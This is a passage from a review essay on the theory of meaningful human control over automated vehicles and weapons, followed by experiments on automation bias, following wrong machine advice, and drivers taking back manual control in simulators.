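Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make tracking precise enough for engineers to use. Their case was the dual-mode car, which either a person or a computer can drive. They started from a model that traffic researchers already knew well, published by John Michon in 1985, which divides driving into three levels:

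- strategic, such as deciding where to go
- tactical, such as overtaking or turning at a junction
- operational, such as steering and braking from moment to moment

Each level limits the ones below it, so a decision to go home rules out some turns and requires others.

If Michon's model were treated as an account of control, a person would control a car to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak. Someone who chooses a destination, switches on the automation and falls asleep would still have strategic control for as long as the car kept heading there. The model also allows software to count as a controller in the same sense as a human, although only a human can be morally responsible for a crash. However, Michon was describing a driver's tasks, which does not require deciding who is to blame.

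The model also covers only the driver. A car's behaviour depends as well on the people who wrote its software and those who wrote the traffic laws, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted a scale that could include them.

### From "steer right" to traffic law

Philosophers of action, who study how people's reasons explain what they do, distinguish proximal from distal intentions. A proximal intention is about what to do now, such as turning the wheel. A distal intention is about something further off, such as being home by seven, and usually belongs to a plan that coordinates many smaller choices. Michael Bratman did much of the work on how such plans guide behaviour, and Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can guide it in a similar way.

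Suppose a driver is on the motorway after work and the car steers right. Several explanations are correct. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order such reasons by how closely they influence the car's behaviour. On an ordinary drive home, the order might be, from closest to most distant:

| Reason for the car's movement | Who typically holds it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|
| To steer right | The driver | Operational |
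| To leave the motorway at this exit | The driver | Tactical |
| To get home safely | The driver | Strategic |
| To go to bed early and do well at work tomorrow | The driver | None, since it is not a driving task |
| To obey the speed limit and the lane markings | Lawmakers and regulators | None |
| To protect everyone on the road from injury | Society | None |

A reason's distance on the scale depends on time and complexity. The plan to get home comes before the turn of the wheel, consists of many such turns, and can affect the car only through them. The speed limit works by restricting how the driver or the software carries out the plan. Only the order of the reasons matters, so when a person on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, the intention to steer away from a crater is still the most proximal reason, even though the vehicle may take about 14 minutes to respond.

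The middle column lists the people who typically hold each kind of reason, but the same person can hold reasons at several distances. Most drivers who want to get home have no view about how hard the car should brake at each bend. Designers are on the scale because their choices about the software also express reasons, such as a preference for leaving a wide gap behind the vehicle in front.

### Less driving and more control

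A level 2 car responds very well to its driver's most proximal intentions. It turns when the driver turns the wheel, slows when the driver presses the brake, and starts steering when the driver switches on the automation. But a car from the 1970s would respond nearly as well, which is why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not think this responsiveness is enough for meaningful human control.

In the roadworks example, the driver might not have touched the controls for several minutes. He intends to let the car steer, and he also has the more general intention of getting home without hurting anyone. These intentions are compatible on a clear road but conflict where the lane markings fade and the car neither handles them nor detects that he is in no state to help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap because the driver has stopped carrying out his general intention and the car has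 not been built to carry it out for him.

Better automation could close the gap. A car that noticed the driver's inattention, slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane would do more of the driving and also respond better to what the driver wants. Under the theory, then, humans can drive less and have more control. We already accept something like this on trains, where passengers choose their destination but not the speed or route. Changing the road can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful control if it had a separate lane without them.

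Some readers will object that a passenger does not control a train in any normal sense. I think the objection is partly about the word "control", but it does identify a risk. If control just meant that the machine does what people would want, any safe machine would count as controlled, and manufacturers could claim human control for a car with no working brake pedal. The theory guards against this with two conditions. Tracking requires that the car would behave differently if the relevant reasons were different, which is much harder to show than a low accident rate. Tracing requires a person who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it. As the car does more of the driving, that person is less likely to be the driver, so a company that uses this theory to claim its cars are under human control should expect to take on more of the responsibility.

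### Whose reasons win?

People's reasons conflict all the time in traffic, and a designer has to decide which ones the car will follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer an example of a policy with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts the automation and drives herself, and the car lets her. When a wrecked car appears in her lane, the car briefly takes over and steers around it, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck later with the automation on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables his steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services,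 because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

Lucy's case is easy, since both intentions are hers and she would presumably be grateful for what the car does. John's is much harder because his car gives society more control by giving him less, so it doesn't simply increase "human control". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like John's and that other policies might give drivers more freedom. They think reasonable people can disagree about which reasons a car should track.

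The two rules also give poor guidance in some ordinary situations. When a pedestrian wants to cross just as a driver wants to go, neither reason is more distal than the other, so the scale cannot rank them. The law should not always override the driver's reasons either. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, note that a person may swerve over a solid line to avoid a collision, as long as the danger justifies it and the person can defend the choice in court afterwards. The rules can allow this only if someone has already ranked the safety of road users above the law about solid lines.

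It also matters who does the ranking. If engineers build cars that speed wherever human drivers usually speed, a company has in effect legalised something an elected parliament prohibited. If pedestrians have to wear devices that buzz when they behave unpredictably, they lose some control over their own conduct to the state or the designers. Mecacci and colleagues treat both as problems of badly distributed control. That seems right, but it leaves open what the right distribution is.

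### Actual reasons or good ones?

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain together with a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. The scale of reasons consists of intentions, plans, values and norms, so it seems to concern what people actually want.

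Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track good reasons rather than motivating reasons. The theory gets much of its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which only makes sense for good reasons. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason every time she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

The difference often has no practical effect, because a driver who misjudges the road usually also wants to arrive alive, and a car that tracks this second wish will drive sensibly. It matters when all of someone's actual wishes are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory supports both readings in such cases. Their condition refers to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which suggests good reasons, but they also hold that the weapon in the unlawful attack tracks its commander's reasons. On Veluwenkamp's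 reading it does not, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though the commander is plainly guilty.

His deeper objection is to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it. Many moral theories hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. For a utilitarian, any reason to prevent the motorcyclist's injury is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the transport minister alike. A car that responds to it responds to all of them equally, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them was in control.

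Veluwenkamp sees three ways for supporters of the theory to respond. They can deny that good reasons are the same for everyone, which would put them at odds with most utilitarians. They can return to actual reasons and find another justification for the theory. Or they can use only tracing, not tracking, to decide who is responsible, the option he prefers.

I find this last option the most plausible too, since almost everyone on the road has a reason to prevent injuries. Its drawback is that courts could no longer use the scale of reasons to decide who should answer for a crash, though engineers could still use it to decide what a car should respond to. Somebody would also have to decide which reasons are good, and it would be odd to describe a car as under human control if it overruled its driver, its maker and the law, even for good reasons.

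### Turning the theory into tests and designs

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into properties that a development team could work towards, in *Meaningful human control* (2022). They proposed four:

1. The people and the machine have an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which they may operate, and the machine stays inside it. This adds moral limits to the technical ones in an operational design domain.
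2. People and machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. A driver who thinks the car has seen the roadworks, when it has not, lacks this.
3. A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property is a useful addition because it lets a designer either improve the driver's ability or reduce the driver's responsibility when the driver cannot do what the manual demands. George and colleagues later built a driving-simulator study around these properties.

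*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results of a Delft project that ran from 2017 to 2021, including a method for scoring tracing. Assessors score each person connected with the car on a six-point scale, with a maximum of 5, for four things: the exercise of operational control, human involvement, the ability to understand and use the system, and the understanding of one's own moral responsibility. They keep the highest score anyone achieves for each of the four, and the lowest of these is the final score. A dual-mode car scored 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement and 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2.

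The method makes it easy to see where a design is weak, but as described it has a serious flaw. If an engineer scores 5 for understanding the car and 1 for accepting responsibility, and a driver scores 1 and 5, the method keeps both 5s. If the other scores are also 5, the car gets full marks. Yet no single person both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it, which is the failure the tracing condition was meant to catch. Taking each person's lower score, and then the highest of those, would give 1 instead. The scores are also subjective, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues say it is beyond the theory to determine how much control a person needs to be responsible, so the method can't show whether 2 out of 5 is enough to blame a driver.

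Tracking is even harder to measure. The project modelled a car that gradually learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The model shows that engineers can write some human reasons into equations, but the researchers had chosen those reasons and could not express the influence of society's values mathematically. Most of the project's applications were desk studies and simulations. The pandemic reduced a planned large simulator experiment to two studies with one participant each, and those participants were the lead researchers.

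The project gathered evidence on tracing outside the laboratory in a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners. They criticised the way driver-assistance systems were coming onto the market because nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that drivers understood them. Eleven people cannot represent a profession, but examiners are well placed to notice such a problem, and it matches the gap that the theory predicts.

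In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (February 2025), Simeon Calvert, a Delft traffic engineer, set out to develop a framework for any autonomous system. He reviewed work on weapons, cars and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. These include tracking and tracing, involving a wide range of people in the design, making clear how human and machine share control, and, new to the theory, having a backup if control fails. His framework places the machine and its user at the centre, then designers, training and the surroundings, and finally regulators and society. He also argues that the theory now covers Mary Cummings's proposal to certify weapons instead of demanding more human control, because a certifier is one of the people to whom a system's behaviour can be traced.

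The framework is a good checklist for finding people a design team has forgotten. Calvert did not test it on a working system, and he admits that tracking is hard to capture because someone must still define and validate the relevant reasons for each machine.

His treatment of learning also needs more defence. He counts a user's growing experience and a machine's own learning as ways to increase meaningful human control. But experience may reduce that control if, as Bainbridge argued, operators stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. And it was learning by machines that led Matthias to think nobody could be responsible. A car that changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory may respond better to people's reasons while becoming harder for anyone to understand, which would improve tracking but weaken tracing.

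## Experiments on following machine advice

Bainbridge argued that operators check a machine less once it has worked well for a long time. Researchers have tested how readily people rely on a machine by giving them computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They look for automation bias, which includes ignoring contrary information in plain view and failing to look for it.

The bias leads to two types of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not signal it, as when a driver overlooks a stopped lorry because the collision warning did not sound. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction or recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign.

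Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to "meaningfully control an AI system". A user who lost that ability would, in Horowitz and Scharre's terms, only be pressing a button.

### Skitka's flight-monitoring experiment

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each sat alone at a computer and "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events in all.

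Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka's team had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways. The team had also told them that the map and gauges were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
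|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | Does not apply | 3.92 (65%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The first type of error has a proper comparison group. Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, and students without an aid almost never missed them. No such comparison is possible for wrong instructions, so the 65% only measures how often these students obeyed. The students also varied widely, from one who resisted all six wrong instructions to the 23% who followed every one.

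The aid still prevented more errors than it caused, about eleven per hundred events compared with about six. If people kept behaving the same way, it would cause more errors than it prevented once it failed on more than about one event in five. But the aid itself was right on about 88 events out of 100, and the students using it were right on 88.7, so their supervision corrected roughly as many errors as it introduced.

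The students relied heavily on the aid, but apparently not because they overestimated it. On average they thought it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. Perhaps they relied on it because checking took effort and they were busy with the joystick.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as reason for alarm about cockpit design. But the participants were students earning course credit, who had little practice and nothing at stake, so experiments with pilots are better evidence about cockpits.

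### Bad advice for pilots

Mary Cummings, the engineer who later argued for certifying weapons, reviewed two such experiments in 2004. In one, pilots used a tool to replan a route during a flight, and 40% of them deferred to the computer when it proposed a poor plan. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, cites this work as a reason not to assume that a human in the loop produces better solutions.

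The other experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001, dealt with ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misidentifies the problem may make it worse. Some pilots had a status display, which only identified the type of icing. Others had a command display, which also recommended what to do. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarise the results in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. When the information was accurate, both displays considerably increased the number of correct responses. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Inaccurate information harmed performance more with the command display.

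Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays over command displays unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A plausible reason is that a pilot who has to work out the response has another chance to notice that something does not fit. But a wrong status display can still mislead, and pilots without a command display lose its help on the many occasions when it is right.

Later evidence on whether to limit a machine to diagnosis is mixed. Manzey and his co-authors gave 56 engineering students a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. The simplest aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student approved. Performance improved with automation, but automation bias appeared with all three aids. Students with the most automated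 aid had more trouble returning to manual work. Limiting a machine to diagnosis may therefore help in some tasks, but it does not reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis.

### Redirecting a missile

Cummings ran her own experiment to settle a design question about the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was developing that an operator could redirect in flight. Earlier Tomahawks had needed no operator after launch, so the job was new. As Cummings described it, one person would supervise 8 to 16 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher detected by its transmissions, the operator would have to choose a missile to divert. That missile needed enough fuel and the right warhead, and diverting it meant giving up its original target.

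The question was how much of this choice to give to the computer. It could filter the list to show only the missiles able to reach the new target, which is level 3 on the ten-step scale of automation, or it could also recommend the best one, which is level 4. Cummings and Guerlain call these options levels 1 and 2, but level 1 means "no assistance", and the computer had already ruled out unsuitable missiles, so level 3 describes the filtered list better.

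Researchers recruited 70 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, trained them for about an hour and a half, and excluded six who did poorly on a quiz. The remaining 64 each worked from a printed table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. A number in a cell gave the time left to redirect that missile. The students circled their choices while classmates timed them with stopwatches.

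Every student did the task once with the filtered table alone and once with a table that also ranked three possible missiles. A black circle marked the best fit and a white circle marked a poor one. For half the students, the instructions included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong. In a real strike, an operator might hear that a second target would probably appear soon and want to save a missile for it.

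Cummings and Guerlain report these results:

- **Speed:** Students decided much faster with the ranked recommendation (F(1, 62) = 37.1, p < .001). They were about as fast when it was wrong as when it was right.
- **Accuracy overall:** Having the recommendation made no significant difference to whether students chose correctly (p = .222).
- **Accuracy when the advice was wrong:** Students with a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than students with a correct one (p = .024).

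Many students may never have noticed the conflict, which would explain the steady speed, but the experiment did not measure what they noticed. Some of the mistakes students made when given wrong advice may have had nothing to do with the advice, because those problems also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which made them harder. The statistical test used for this result is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, but the comparison appears to be between two groups of students. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect.

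They nevertheless decided to leave the recommendation out of the next prototype. The computer would find and display the available missiles, and the operator would choose without a ranking. They planned to reconsider after watching people use a more realistic version. The precaution was reasonable for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, but it gave up a clear gain in speed to avoid a harm they had measured less well. Speed could matter a great deal to an operator who has only minutes to redirect a missile.

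Operators may also turn to the computer most when they have the least time to check it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and analysed data from 16 participants. In a scenario where new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left, the odds of using the automated planner were twice as high, with no significant change in performance. The person who did best under pressure trusted the algorithm, accepted its plan and then changed a single pair of missiles. Relying on a machine can be a good strategy, particularly for operators who still look for improvements to its plan.

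### Can an interface be a moral buffer?

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued more broadly that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from the harm they do. Part of the distance is physical, because an operator may be 1,000 miles from the target. The rest comes from treating the computer as the decision-maker, so a commander can think of himself as merely following its recommendation.

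She supports this mostly by analogy. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Her other examples include a hospital program that predicts whether further treatment would be futile, which could let staff feel that the computer had decided to end life support. They also include a military planning tool whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog.

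None of the experiments on wrong advice tests this claim. They recorded button presses, choices and decision times, and nobody's choice could hurt anyone. A student may circle the wrong missile and feel fully responsible for the mistake, or choose correctly without thinking about the people at the target. Milgram studied willingness to cause harm, but he varied how close the victim was, and no computer gave advice. Cummings also overstates the evidence on obedience when she writes that 39 of Skitka's 40 students "almost always" followed wrong instructions. Nearly all of them did so at least once, but on average they followed about four of the six wrong instructions.

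Skitka's questionnaire addresses responsibility a little more directly. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types. But responsibility for watching a gauge is very different from responsibility for a death. The students also answered after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they did.

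Other experiments tested the reverse effect, whether holding people accountable makes them check the automation more. Cummings cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both types. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability made no significant difference among professional pilots. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may already have been more careful. A test of the moral buffer would need to vary the interface and measure whether people felt less responsible for a serious outcome or became more willing to cause one.

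### What reduces the bias?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They thought the bias was partly a problem of attention, because people with several tasks look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling.

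A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports much of this. It used the same flight task with 144 students, and half the crews had one person while half had two. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either type of error, even though both people were told to monitor the system. Adding "Verify" to every instruction from the aid did not help, nor did telling people that they must verify.

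One kind of training partly worked. When the researchers explained the two types of error and how to avoid them, students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that this training reduced errors of commission but not omission. It is easier to remember to check an instruction on the screen than to keep looking for events that nobody has announced. The result is compatible with the review if "prevent" means eliminate, since the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

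Seeing the aid fail also seems to help. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies with the life-support task that recorded which readings people opened before they accepted a diagnosis. Most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly, and people checked less if the aid had never failed during their training. In the 2012 experiments, a failure affected trust and checking more strongly than a period of reliable operation. Trainees may therefore learn more from occasional bad advice in a simulator than from a warning in a manual.

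Why people follow wrong advice also matters for blame. Manzey and his co-authors distinguish three causes: some people don't check the other information, some see it but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, compare failing to consult contrary evidence to negligence, and describe following the advice despite knowing the evidence as an unwarranted transfer of trust to the machine. People who looked at the evidence without taking it in are harder to classify, and blaming them seems harsher.

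### Knowledge of AI

Understanding how AI works might also make people better at judging its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested this with a survey experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a drawing of an aircraft showed a friend or an enemy, usually by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice and chose at random whether it was right.

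Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with no background would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. They explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident in their knowledge.

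The downward half of the curve is weaker than it looks. The 16% figure is the prediction from Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients for a perfect background score of 1, but the highest score anyone obtained was 0.86, where the prediction is about 19%. The predicted peak is at about 0.42, and roughly three-quarters of the respondents scored below 0.32, so for most of them more background went with more switching. A short introduction to AI might make people rely on it more, or other differences between people could explain the pattern, since Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI.

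Half the advice was meant to be correct, so changing an answer was also not necessarily an error. Respondents had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. More background seemed to help some people use the advice well. Among those with low confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using it rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

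*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when the AI gave wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also responded to information about how thoroughly the AI had been tested, but it made no significant difference to these members of the public.

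That is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI mistakes. Cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot substitute for random assignment.

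Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public showed algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because they meant to count only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer, but their total is about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If they did, someone who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

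Showing people more about the basis of a recommendation has not solved the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, compared several interfaces for AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and it gives separate rates for two of them. People accepted correct advice 67.8% of the time with the first and 77.4% with the second, but they successfully rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the first and only 35.4% with the second. They agreed with the AI more without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Across all trials, they responded appropriately about 62% of the time with the first interface and 67% with the second, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

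### From staged failures to everyday work

These experiments provide good evidence that advice can cause errors, because researchers can give people the same problem with and without advice, or with right and wrong advice. To observe enough errors, researchers have to make the machine fail far more often than an operator would normally accept. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the scripted aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time.

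How often automation bias causes errors in service depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow wrong advice. If a cockpit system gave bad advice once in 10,000 uses and pilots followed it 65% of the time, they would make 65 such errors in a million uses. But the 65% would probably change if the system became more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators of a better machine would therefore get bad advice less often, but might be less likely to catch it. Even on similar life-support tasks, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% in one study to 75% in another.

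Working operators also know things about their equipment that a volunteer cannot learn in an hour. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic controllers in the UK, found that controllers work safely with tools that are not always dependable. They learn from experience and from colleagues where each tool goes wrong, and they have workarounds ready. The study suggests that some operators develop judgement that laboratory volunteers lack, although it was not an experiment and does not give an error rate. To measure how often bad advice misleads operators, researchers would need a record of every occasion when the advice was wrong, including those when an operator noticed in time.

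## Experiments on taking back manual control

A driver who spots a machine's mistake still has to correct it, which usually means taking over control. Most experiments on takeovers use driving simulators, where researchers can give every driver the same emergency without hurting anyone. They usually measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over (or from the start of the danger, if there is no request) until the driver first deliberately uses the brake or steering wheel.

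### The steps of a takeover

When the car in the earlier example drifts towards the motorcyclist at the roadworks, its driver has to do five things:

1. **Notice** that something is wrong, from an alarm, the road or the feel of the car.
2. **Understand** what is happening, including where the motorcyclist is and what the car is doing.
3. **Decide** whether to brake, steer or do both.
4. **Act**, which may first mean putting down a phone and getting hands and feet back to the controls.
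5. **Stabilise** the car afterwards, so that one swerve does not lead to another.

The steps can overlap, since many drivers grab the wheel before they know why they need it. Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act, so it leaves out the last step, and a driver can take over quickly but still control the car poorly. *Highly Automated Driving*, a Delft thesis, notes that earlier studies found drivers need a transition period to steady the car after they resume control.

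### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how early a car must warn a driver who has stopped paying attention. In a BMW simulator, 32 company employees played a visual search game while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road unless it signalled them to take over, as in level 3 on the car industry's automation scale. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the car immediately sounded a tone and showed an icon. At that moment, half the drivers were 5 seconds (about 170 metres) from the crash and half were 7 seconds (about 230 metres) away. A separate group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

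Drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after an average of 2.06 seconds and first steered after 2.27. Those given 7 seconds first braked after an average of 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65. They used at least half of the extra two seconds before braking or steering, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. They also braked less and more often steered around the crash without braking. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

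The automated group also handled the car more roughly. With 5 seconds, their peak acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s², against 2.89 for the manual drivers, and with 7 seconds it was 5.67 against 1.78. Even with 7 seconds, the automated group was rougher than the manual drivers with 5. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder. The next lane was empty in the experiment, but on a real motorway some of these drivers might have hit a car in their blind spot.

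The manual drivers had no game to play, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of distraction. That matters less for a level 3 car, which is supposed to let people do other things. The groups were also small, with 28 automated and 13 manual drivers left after exclusions. The experiment is good evidence that 7 seconds was not enough to restore normal driving in this emergency, but it cannot establish how much time would be.

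### What changes takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted.

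Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study to find out what makes the difference. The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second shorter |
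| Takeover request, against none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Request by sound, against a visual request only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |

Drivers who have plenty of time to take over tend to use it, perhaps to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time may mean that the driver was being careful. A short one may mean that the driver was in trouble. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against designing for a low average takeover time and would rather give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors. They also think drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. In one of the experiments they cite, moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing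 the request.

Many of the average takeover times are misleadingly short because participants had practised. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year is more like a participant in the first trial, but probably slower, because participants know they are in an experiment.

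Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. If 99 drivers each take 2.5 seconds and the hundredth takes 20, the average is still about 2.7. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review which argued that, for this reason, designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the population. The published averages also omit participants who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues say their results, nearly all of which come from simulators, cannot be used to estimate crash risk or set a safe warning time.

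Some newer studies measure how well people take over as well as how fast. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in nine combinations of traffic and distracting task. It recorded their reaction time, their ratings of their own takeovers, objective measures of takeover quality, their understanding of the situation and their spare mental capacity.

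### When no warning comes

In a silent failure, the machine fails to handle a hazard and does not warn the operator, usually because it has not detected the hazard. The operator has to notice the problem unaided. This is a central case for level 2 cars, whose drivers are not guaranteed a warning.

Most of the research is about the easier problem of taking over in response to a request. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions with no takeover request. When the same study tested both conditions, drivers reacted faster with a request. The 34 averages were still slightly shorter overall, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but that comparison is misleading because studies without a request more often involved level 2 automation, where the participants' job was to watch the road.

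A display might help drivers catch silent failures by keeping them informed before anything goes wrong. In a simulator study of 48 people, *From Awareness to Intent* (Liu and He, 2026) tested several displays that project information onto the driver's view of the road. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. Such displays cannot point out a hazard that the car has missed. At best, they may help a driver who is looking see that the car's model of the road is wrong.

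### Which flying skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but they may spend years supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 hours of flying, in a NASA simulator. Each had a copilot who followed orders but did not offer advice or point out problems.

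The pilots' hand and eye skills were mostly intact. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing them which way to steer, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they practised the last of these at least sometimes, but the pilots still made few serious errors. They sometimes did better with less automation. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds with the steering display and automatic throttle, but only 6% without either.

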